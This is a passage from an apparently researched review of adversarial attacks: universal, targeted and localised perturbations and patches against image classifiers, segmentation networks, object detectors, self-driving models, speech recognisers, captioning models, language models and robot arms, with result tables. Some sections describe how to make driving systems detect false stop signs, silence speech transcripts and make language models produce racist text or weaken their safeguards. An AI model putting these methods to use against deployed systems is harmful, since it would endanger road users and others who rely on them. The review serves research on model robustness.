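| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.4% | 45.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
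| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 11.3% | 13.9% |

Self-universality helped in every row, but much more with cross-entropy than with the stronger logit loss. The method also stops the gradient from fading during long runs with cross-entropy, so better optimisation may explain part of the larger gain. Using the cropped pieces alone raised the average success rate only from 9.8% to 10.9%, and matching the internal responses raised it to 15.6%. The method also needs many steps to help. After 20 steps instead of 300, it reduced success from 27.1% to 6.2% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

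### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements are compatible because they make different comparisons. Park and colleagues compared perturbations made for one image with perturbations that can't depend on the image. Wei and colleagues compared two ways of making a perturbation for one image and tested both on that image. A self-universal perturbation can still use whatever in the image suggests the target, and it does not have to work on any other image.

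Wei and colleagues conclude more broadly that more universal perturbations transfer better. For targeted attacks, the evidence is against this when the perturbations must also work on other images. In the "sea lion" experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the target class of a universal perturbation hardly transferred except between two closely related networks. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports that universal perturbations transfer better than image-specific ones across models and datasets. Including transfer across datasets favours universal perturbations, because they are designed to work on new images. The comparison across models may also differ for untargeted attacks, which Park and colleagues did not test.

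A plausible reading is that a moderate requirement removes accidental details of the perturbation, while full universality also removes useful ones. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns targeted attacks on models that handle images and text, offers a formula for the benefit of moderate requirements. It treats the gradient from each crop of an image as a shared part plus a part peculiar to that crop. If the gradients vary by σ² and have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n crops is at most

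σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · ρσ².

The first term, which comes from peculiarities of single crops, shrinks as n grows, but the second, which comes from what the crops have in common, does not. With ρ = 0.1, ten crops reduce the bound to 0.19σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.1σ². In the paper's experiments, ten crops improved the attack, and a hundred improved it a little further.

Shift tolerance also improves transfer when attackers build it into image-specific perturbations. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, moved untargeted perturbations by up to five pixels and measured how often they still fooled the network. Attacks whose perturbations tolerated these shifts better usually transferred better. Liu and Wang then averaged the gradient over 30 randomly shifted copies of the perturbation at each step. Adding this to a common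 momentum-based attack on ResNet-50 raised the average success rate on eight other networks from 28% to 42%, and on ResNet-50 itself from 94.9% to 97.0%.

Localisation can help in a similar way. *Everywhere Attack* observes that different networks rely on different parts of a picture to recognise the same target class, so a perturbation that concentrates its evidence in one place may miss the part that matters to an unseen network. The method divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random at each step. It requires the perturbation to produce the target class from each of these blocks alone, with the rest of the picture blank, as well as from the whole image. Added to self-universality, it raised the average target success on four unseen networks from 42.2% to 50.7% for perturbations made on ResNet-50, and from 9.6% to 16.0% for those made on VGG-16. An earlier version of the paper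 suggests that the method transfers better because it relies on local features instead of fragile interactions between distant parts of the image.

The same requirement also made perturbations more universal. The team optimised targeted perturbations on a plain grey image and added them to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, requiring single blocks to work raised the success rate from 19.2% to 61.5% with cross-entropy and from 64.9% to 70.5% with the logit loss. An extra requirement could raise success here because the perturbations were not optimised on the test photographs. It also changed how the perturbations looked. The one for "chickadee" contained a single large bird without the requirement and at least four small ones with it.

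### Whether a patch works by being salient

A universal patch has to contain its own evidence for the target, much as a universal perturbation does. Brown and colleagues proposed that the patch works by being far more salient to the network than any real object. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item matters most, and the patch exploits this.

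Karmon and colleagues disputed this with a gradient test. They took 2,800 photographs with a universal patch in the corner and changed the whole picture step by step, either towards the original class or away from the target. They added up the changes and looked for the patch-sized square with the most activity. That square overlapped the patch in at most 0.7% of cases when they measured activity by the largest single change, and in at most 5.4% when they used the sum of changes. A square placed at random would overlap the patch about 2.7% of the time. In one example, a network mistook a sports car for an iPod, and the correction emphasised the front of the car but barely changed the patch.

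The test finds where small changes would most easily undo the error, which isn't necessarily where the error came from. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a given pair of classes is the same for every image, so the most active square would be in the same place with or without a patch. The test could not find the patch even if the patch alone had decided the label. These results therefore don't refute Brown's account, but they show that gradients are a poor way to locate a patch.

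Grad-CAM, a widely used explanation method, comes closer to measuring what Brown and colleagues meant. It takes the activations in a later layer of the network, weights them by their effect on a class's score, and turns the result into a heatmap of the image. A region therefore stands out only if it activates the network strongly. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) applied Grad-CAM to targeted patches, each made for one image and covering 8% of it. On VGG-19, 76.3% of the heat fell on ordinary patches, which supports Brown's account.

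They then added a term to the patch's loss that penalises heat inside the patch.

| Network | Heat on ordinary patch | Heat on hidden patch | Target success, ordinary | Target success, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

An evenly spread heatmap would put 8.2% on the patch, so the hidden patches did not stand out. Hiding them lowered target success by 6 to 22 percentage points. A patch can therefore work without being salient in this sense, although less reliably.

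Universal patches can be hidden from heatmaps too. Subramanya and colleagues made one for each of 20 target classes, using a network specially trained to give accurate heatmaps. At most 3.7% of the heat fell on the hidden patches, and all but "cow" (34.3%) reached their target on at least 84% of images. Some patches were hidden even without the extra term. The ordinary "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6% of images with no measurable heat on it, whereas 98.2% of the heat fell on the "tv" patch.

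Only the patch differs between the original and altered pictures, so Subramanya and colleagues conclude that a heatmap that misses the patch does not show the true cause of the error. The result was less clear with a second explanation method, which tests directly whether each region matters by sliding a small black box over the picture and recording how far the target's score falls. The hidden patches still accounted for 31.6% of its heatmap, compared with 80.4% for ordinary patches.

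Later work found both patterns. Bold patches usually stand out in heatmaps, but faint ones often do not. In *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, a 2023 paper on patches that look like ordinary pictures, the heat moved mainly onto the patch, yet the network did not predict the object the patch showed. For the near-invisible, image-specific patches of *IAP*, the hottest point lay outside the patch on 53.7% of images for ResNet-50 and on more than 70% for every other network tested.

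The network's design also affects whether a patch has to be salient. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence for networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then alter only a few features and has to give them abnormally high values to change the label, so the defence can find and mask them. In most networks, later features depend on much larger areas, so a patch can also influence features centred outside it. This may be how hidden patches keep working while the heatmap highlights other parts of the image.

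## The three properties beyond image classification

The reach of a patch's influence matters more when a model gives many outputs instead of one label. An image classifier combines evidence from the whole picture into a single label, so a sticker in the corner can change it. Other models label every pixel, list the objects in a scene, transcribe speech or move a robot arm, and each kind of output needs its own definition of a successful attack.

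| Model | Output | A targeted attack succeeds if | The counterpart of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | A class for every pixel | The labels match a chosen map | A patch |
| Object detector | A list of boxes, each with a class | A chosen object appears in the list | A patch, usually on an object |
| Speech recogniser | A transcript | The transcript matches or contains a chosen phrase | A short sound |
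| Language model | Text | The text matches or contains chosen words | A few added words |
| Robot model | A series of movements | The robot makes a chosen movement | An object in the camera's view |

A universal perturbation still has to work on new inputs, but depending on the model, these may be photographs, objects, spoken sentences or tasks.

### A label for every pixel

A segmentation network gives each pixel a class such as "road", "car" or "person". Almost any perturbation changes some of these labels, so the fooling rate no longer has a clear meaning, as Chaubey and colleagues point out. In a targeted attack, the target is a whole map of labels. The attack can succeed on only some of the pixels, so researchers usually report the share whose label matches the map.

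*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that a universal perturbation could control such a map. Each label depends on a large area of the image, and these areas overlap. A change that gives one pixel its target label may take the target label away from its neighbour, so the attacker can't treat each pixel separately.

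They used projected gradient descent, averaging the gradient over all the training images and taking 60 steps of size 1 per value. To reduce competition between pixels, they excluded from the loss any pixel that the model already assigned its target label with more than 75% confidence.

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a convolutional network, on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 19 classes. Their target was the label map of one arbitrary street, and a single perturbation had to make the network output that map for 500 new images of other streets. Poursaeed and colleagues later tested their generator on the same type of network with the same target map, and also made image-specific perturbations.

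| ℓ∞ budget | Universal, by Metzen and colleagues | Universal, by Poursaeed and colleagues | Image-specific, by Poursaeed and colleagues | Cost of universality with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 79.5% | 87.0% | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 96.3% | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% | 1.0 point |

The gap in success rate between universal and image-specific perturbations narrows in percentage points as the budget grows, but this is partly because both rates approach 100%. The relative number of failures shows no clear trend. The universal perturbation left 1.6 times as many pixels without the target label as the image-specific one at a budget of 5, 2.1 times as many at 10 and 1.6 times as many at 20.

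At a budget of 10, making a targeted attack universal lowered its score by 37 points in the four-way comparison on classifiers, and by 4 points here. Some of the difference comes from scoring by pixel. A perturbation that gets 92% of the pixels right in every picture scores 92%, even if it never reproduces the whole map. Street scenes also have much in common, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so the network's output for an unaltered picture already matches part of the target. The 60.9% that Metzen and colleagues report for a budget of 2 must include some of this agreement.

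For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and the correct map. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both maps assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one map assigns to it. Averaged over the classes, the overlap was 12.8%, 4.0% and 2.1% with universal perturbations at the three budgets, and 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4% with image-specific ones. On clean images, the network of Metzen and colleagues scored 64.8%. Making the perturbation universal again weakens the attack only a little. The targeted and untargeted results can't be compared to find how much targeting weakens an attack, because matching pixels and overlap are different scales.

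### Hiding the pedestrians

A fixed map would look odd from a moving car, so Metzen and colleagues also tried to remove only the pedestrians from the map. For each training image, they took the network's own prediction and replaced each pedestrian pixel's label with that of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. They looked for one perturbation that would produce the corresponding edited map for every image.

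This is the segmentation counterpart of fooling a classifier on some classes while sparing the others, and the attacker faces the same trade-off between the two goals. The table shows how the results on new images change with the loss's weight on pedestrian pixels, at a budget of 10.

| Weight on pedestrian pixels | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 96% |
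| 90% | 70% | 94% |
| 99% | 83% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 89% |
| 99.99% | 92% | 86% |

Equal weights work badly because pedestrians fill only a small part of most pictures. With the highest weight on hiding pedestrians, the perturbation hid every pedestrian pixel in the training images but only 92% of those in new images. Doubling the budget raised this only to 93%, so the perturbation was strong enough but overfitted to the training images. Making it out of smaller repeated tiles, which leaves fewer values to fit, hid more pedestrians but preserved less of the background.

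The fixed-map perturbation also worked on CamVid, another set of street scenes, where 78% of pixels took their target label. On a different network, PSPNet, it reduced the overlap with the correct map from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the target map was only 9.5%. Targeted perturbations for classifiers also often cause errors on other networks without producing the chosen output.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes universal attacks on networks that estimate the distance to each point in a picture, and on image search, including Google Images. These systems output distances or ranked lists of pictures instead of classes, so the success of an untargeted attack on them is a matter of degree.

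### Object detectors

A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and gives the box a class and a confidence score. It can err by missing an object, misclassifying it, putting the box in the wrong place or reporting something that isn't there. An untargeted attacker may accept any of these errors, but most researchers pick one, usually missed objects.

Each box depends mostly on the pixels in and around it, so a patch on one person's shirt may hide that person and leave someone across the street visible. The patch may also affect other boxes, because the areas that a detector uses for different boxes are large and overlap. Still, an attacker who wants to hide everyone would normally expect to need a patch on each person, and researchers usually test patches this way. A universal patch is then a design that works on most objects of a kind, rather than a single sticker that hides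 everything in the scene.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a patch at the centre of each object and measured the mean average precision of three detectors. A detector scores 100% if it finds every object and reports nothing else. They made the patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and used SSD only for testing. The table gives results on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and includes AdvPatch, an earlier method that used only YOLOv5.

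| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| AdvPatch, made on YOLOv5 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

The grey patch is an important control because any square in the middle of an object hides part of it. The optimised patch lowered SSD's score by 25 points more than the grey patch did, even though SSD was not used to train it. When Zhu and colleagues included SSD among the training detectors, its score was between 21.0% and 30.7%, depending on the combination. SSD therefore scored 1 to 11 points higher when the attacker had no access to it.

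Ready-made patches for image classifiers transferred much less well, but they had to make the classifier output a chosen class such as "banana" or "sock". A patch that only has to lower detectors' confidence has an easier task, and this difference in task probably matters more than the difference between classifiers and detectors.

Retraining a detector on patches helps only up to a point. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv10 to find people with patches on them, made new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. Grey squares lowered the detector's precision on people from 0.59 to 0.52. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, the optimised patches lowered it by another 0.10 on average. Patches from later rounds did more damage than those from the first, including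 to other detectors. Training on the patches from all previous rounds made the detectors more robust, but Bayer and colleagues conclude that this is not enough by itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a similar limit when they retrained a classifier on universal perturbations.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

A false detection is dangerous only if the car acts on it. A driving system combines information from many frames, so a brief error may have no effect. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a patch meant to make a self-driving car detect a stop sign on a pedestrian's T-shirt.

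Their patch had to be universal, targeted and localised. It also had to transfer to a driving system they had not trained it on, and to pass for a picture of a red camellia. They chose the camellia after other pictures, such as a mountain scene, had worked badly, because its colour and shape resemble a stop sign's.

They trained the patch on YOLOv5 with the method of Brown and colleagues, using simulated street images from five towns. In a first test, the same detector reported a stop sign in 32.6% of cases with the patch and in 0.7% with the unaltered flower. They then replaced the real stop sign at a junction in a sixth town with pedestrians. The car ran Simlingo, a driving system that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. Of 27 available systems, it was the only one that stopped properly for stop signs and drove on without them.

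An attack succeeded only if the car came to a complete stop and Simlingo gave a stop sign as the reason. The table shows the number of successes in ten runs.

| T-shirts | One pedestrian, standing | One pedestrian, walking | Two pedestrians, standing | Two pedestrians, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower without the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

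The two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and stood so that the halves formed the whole from the camera's position. When walking, they kept pace with the car so that the picture stayed in view.

The attack failed on a single pedestrian mainly because the patch was too small. A T-shirt seen from a car covers a small part of the image, and no choice of colours made up for this. When the team enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a stop sign, the attack worked.

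The result for two walking pedestrians is weak evidence that the adversarial pattern matters. If the flower worked just as well without the pattern, the patch would still lead by two or more successes in ten runs about a third of the time. Simlingo's output also contained slightly more reports of stop signs per run with the plain flower (23.0) than with the patch (22.3), compared with 13.0 with plain shirts, so a large red flower near a junction may be enough without the pattern. The successful version is also less universal, because two people have to line up for one camera and match the speed of one car.

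### Driving models that give advice in words

Some experimental driving systems describe the road and recommend an action in ordinary language. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on three of them (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD), also in CARLA. At a pedestrian crossing, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on. On a motorway, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a barrier.

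The attack used no gradients. It sent each model about 6,000 images and adjusted the patch to bring the answers closer in meaning to a target sentence.

| Patch made on | Tested on | Success at the crossing | Success on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The same model | 71.7–84.4% | 73.9–85.7% |
| One model | Another model | 58.3–72.1% | 61.7–74.3% |

A single patch made on all three models together succeeded 63.5% to 69.8% of the time. Fernandez and colleagues call this patch universal, but they mean that it works on several models.

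These rates are surprisingly high for such a small patch. When the car had to decide, the patch at the crossing filled 5% to 7% of the image's width, or less than 1% of its area if the patch appeared roughly square. The targeted effect also transferred far better than it did for whole-image perturbations on ImageNet classifiers.

The task is much easier than forcing one class out of 1,000 because a driver has only a handful of options. It is also easier because the team made a separate patch for each scenario and tested it in five runs of that scenario. The patch had to work at changing distances and despite small differences between runs, but not on new streets, so it is universal in a much narrower sense than a sticker that works on most photographs.

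### Short sounds

In speech, time takes the place of position in an image, so the counterpart of a patch is a short sound. The attacker usually does not know what the victim will say or when.

Universal perturbations that cover a whole recording came first. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, attacked several networks that classify recordings, with success rates above 85.0% for targeted attacks and above 83.1% for untargeted ones. Since both figures are lower limits, they don't show that targeted attacks were easier, but they give no sign of the large drop in success that targeting causes on ImageNet. Cao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models*, found universal perturbations that make a speech recogniser output a chosen transcript, even for recordings they had not used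 to make the perturbation.

In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) shortened the perturbation to less than a second. During training, they varied the delay between the start of the speech and the start of the perturbation so that it would work at any moment, just as Brown and colleagues moved their patch around the image. They also shaped it to resemble background sounds. The attack succeeded on average in over 89.6% of attempts indoors and 76.0% inside vehicles with loud engine and road noise.

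*AdvPulse* attacked systems that recognise a speaker or one of ten spoken commands, so its target was one of a few labels. Modern speech recognisers can output any sentence. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) tested 13 of them by placing a sound of about one second before the speech. They aimed either to add a chosen phrase to the start of an otherwise correct transcript or to replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. Replacement counted as a success only if every word matched.

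| Recognisers | Chosen phrase added | Word errors in the rest | Whole transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 and OmniASR-CTC (five models) | 94.2–99.9% | 1–4% | Not attempted |
| OmniASR-LLM (two models) | 99.9–100% | 2% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Whisper (six models) | 92.1–99.7% | 10–21% | 83.9–99.6% |

The models in the first row transcribe each moment of sound largely independently of the others. A short sound can therefore add words but has little effect on the text that follows, much as a patch mainly affects nearby boxes in a detector.

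OmniASR-LLM and Whisper have a decoder that writes the transcript one piece at a time and takes into account everything it has already written. This design makes newer recognisers better at using context, but it also lets a localised perturbation control the entire output. If one second of sound at the beginning of a much longer recording makes the decoder write the attacker's sentence and then the marker that ends a transcript, the decoder stops, and the victim's words never appear. Other researchers had used the same weakness in 2024 to silence Whisper.

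The same dependence makes the first task harder, because a disturbance at the start can spread. Whisper made more errors in the rest of the transcript than the older kind of model did.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make transcripts wrong without aiming for a particular text. They measured the error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It was close to 100% for all six Whisper models, the same rate an empty transcript would give. It was 151% and 181% for the two OmniASR-LLM models, so their transcripts must have contained many extra words.

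When the sounds were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, they added the chosen phrase in 91.5% of attempts and replaced the transcript in 89.5%. For this test, the team had trained the sounds with simulated echoes, noise and up to two seconds of silence before and after the sound.

A sound that comes first has an advantage over a patch because nothing competes with it at the same moment. But the attacker has to play it before the victim speaks, whereas *AdvPulse* can interrupt a sentence. Liu and colleagues also made a separate sound for each model and goal, with full access to the model's gradients, so the high success rates show how well a universal, targeted and localised attack can work against a known recogniser, but not how well it would work against an unfamiliar one.

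### A few words

A language model reads text as a series of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot make a faint change to a word. The natural budget is the number of words the attacker may add or replace. A few words added before a text are localised in the same sense as a sound added before a recording, and they are universal if they have the same effect on almost any text that follows.

Wallace and colleagues introduced such universal triggers in 2019. According to *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026), they found words that, when placed before the input to GPT-2, an early large language model, could make it write racist text. They targeted a kind of text rather than an exact sentence, so many outputs would have counted as success. Researchers have since found text that can weaken AI assistants' safeguards when added to many different requests.

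Unlike a patch, which hides the pixels beneath it, a trigger leaves the original text intact. The model still receives all of that text, so the trigger has to outweigh it or change how the model interprets it.

### Captions

An attack can make an image-captioning model describe a picture poorly or write text the attacker chose. The whole-image perturbation of Huang and colleagues did only the first, lowering caption scores without forcing any particular words.

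Parekh attempted the second kind with changes to a small part of the picture. The attack was on BLIP, an older captioning model whose vision transformer uses tiles of 16 by 16 pixels on pictures of 384 by 384. It works as follows:

1. It runs the model on a batch of photographs and records which tiles receive the most attention, meaning the most weight when the network combines information from different tiles.
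2. It picks the tiles that rank highest most often across the batch.
3. It optimises the contents of those tiles so that the model is likely to write "a picture of a" followed by the chosen word.

The attacker then puts the same altered tiles on every new picture. Parekh made the tiles using 20 photographs of people and tested them on 50 photographs of varied objects and scenes. Across eleven harmless target words, the attack succeeded in about half of attempts with three tiles, 84% with five and 94% with seven, which cover 1.2% of the picture.

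The choice of word mattered much more when the area was small. With three tiles, success ranged from 10% for "wires" to 80% for "bottle". With seven, it ranged from 86% for "dough" to 100% for "cake". Averaging over a few easy words would therefore have made three tiles look almost sufficient.

The attacker controlled less of the caption than these rates suggest. One published example reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", in which only the bottle came from the attack. The tiles don't have to touch, so the perturbed area is a set of small patches rather than one connected region.

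Parekh also tried scattering the changes over single pixels, which required altering far more of the picture. For "balloon", the attack succeeded 76% of the time with 20% of the pixels changed and 98% with 27%. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, could fool convolutional classifiers by changing 0.1% of the pixels. Their attack chose pixels separately for each photograph and accepted any wrong class, while Parekh's had to work on all photographs and produce a chosen word. The transformer may add to the difference because it processes the picture in tiles. Altering a whole tile gives the attacker control of that tile, while scattered pixels change many tiles slightly.

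The experiment covers only one model, whose weights the attacker could see. But it shows that one localised design can put a chosen word into the captions of most photographs.

### Robot arms

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and directly produce a robot's movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models, Pi0 and RDT, with a patterned ball of 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace. The ball is a three-dimensional patch that covers a small part of each camera's view, but its position in the image and its visible side change as the arm moves.

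The team could only run the models and observe the results, so they repeatedly made two opposite random changes to the pattern, compared how much each disturbed the robot, and moved the pattern in the more harmful direction. They rewarded patterns that made tasks fail, drew the arm off its usual path or made it change direction often.

The table gives the robot's average completion rate in simulation across 13 tasks, such as opening a laptop or picking up two bottles. The harder setting adds irrelevant objects and lighting changes.

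| Model | Setting | Without the ball | With the ball | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Easy | 60% | 27% | 32.3 points |
| RDT | Hard | 33% | 2% | 31.2 points |
| Pi0 | Easy | 77% | 37% | 39.9 points |
| Pi0 | Hard | 36% | 2% | 33.8 points |

The drops in percentage points are similar, but in the easy setting the robots still completed almost half of the tasks they would otherwise have managed, compared with about one in twenty in the hard setting.

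The comparison is with a workspace that has no ball, so part of the effect might come from the unfamiliar ball itself rather than its pattern. Another experiment suggests that this part is small. When Yang and colleagues optimised the pattern only to make the arm change direction, the ball lowered success by just 8 to 12 points, and a plain ball would probably have lowered it by no more than that.

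The ball also lowered success more when more cameras could see it, by 31 to 40 points with all three cameras and 14 to 19 with only one. A ball with a radius of 5 cm was less effective than one of 3 cm, which the team attributes to the larger ball moving partly out of the picture more often. In tests of five of the tasks on a real robot, a printed ball lowered success by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0.

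These results all measure task failure. The same pattern worked for both models and all 13 tasks, although the team had used those tasks to make it, and the attack did not specify where the arm should go. There are far more ways to drop a bottle than to put it where the attacker wants it, so these success rates are little evidence of how hard it would be to force a chosen movement.

An attack on drones comes closer to that goal. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe work by Hanfeld and colleagues, who had one drone carry printed patches in front of another that was following a person. The second drone lost track of the person and followed the patches, so whoever flew the first drone could lead it away. This control came from moving the patches continually, which isn't possible with a sticker fixed to a wall.
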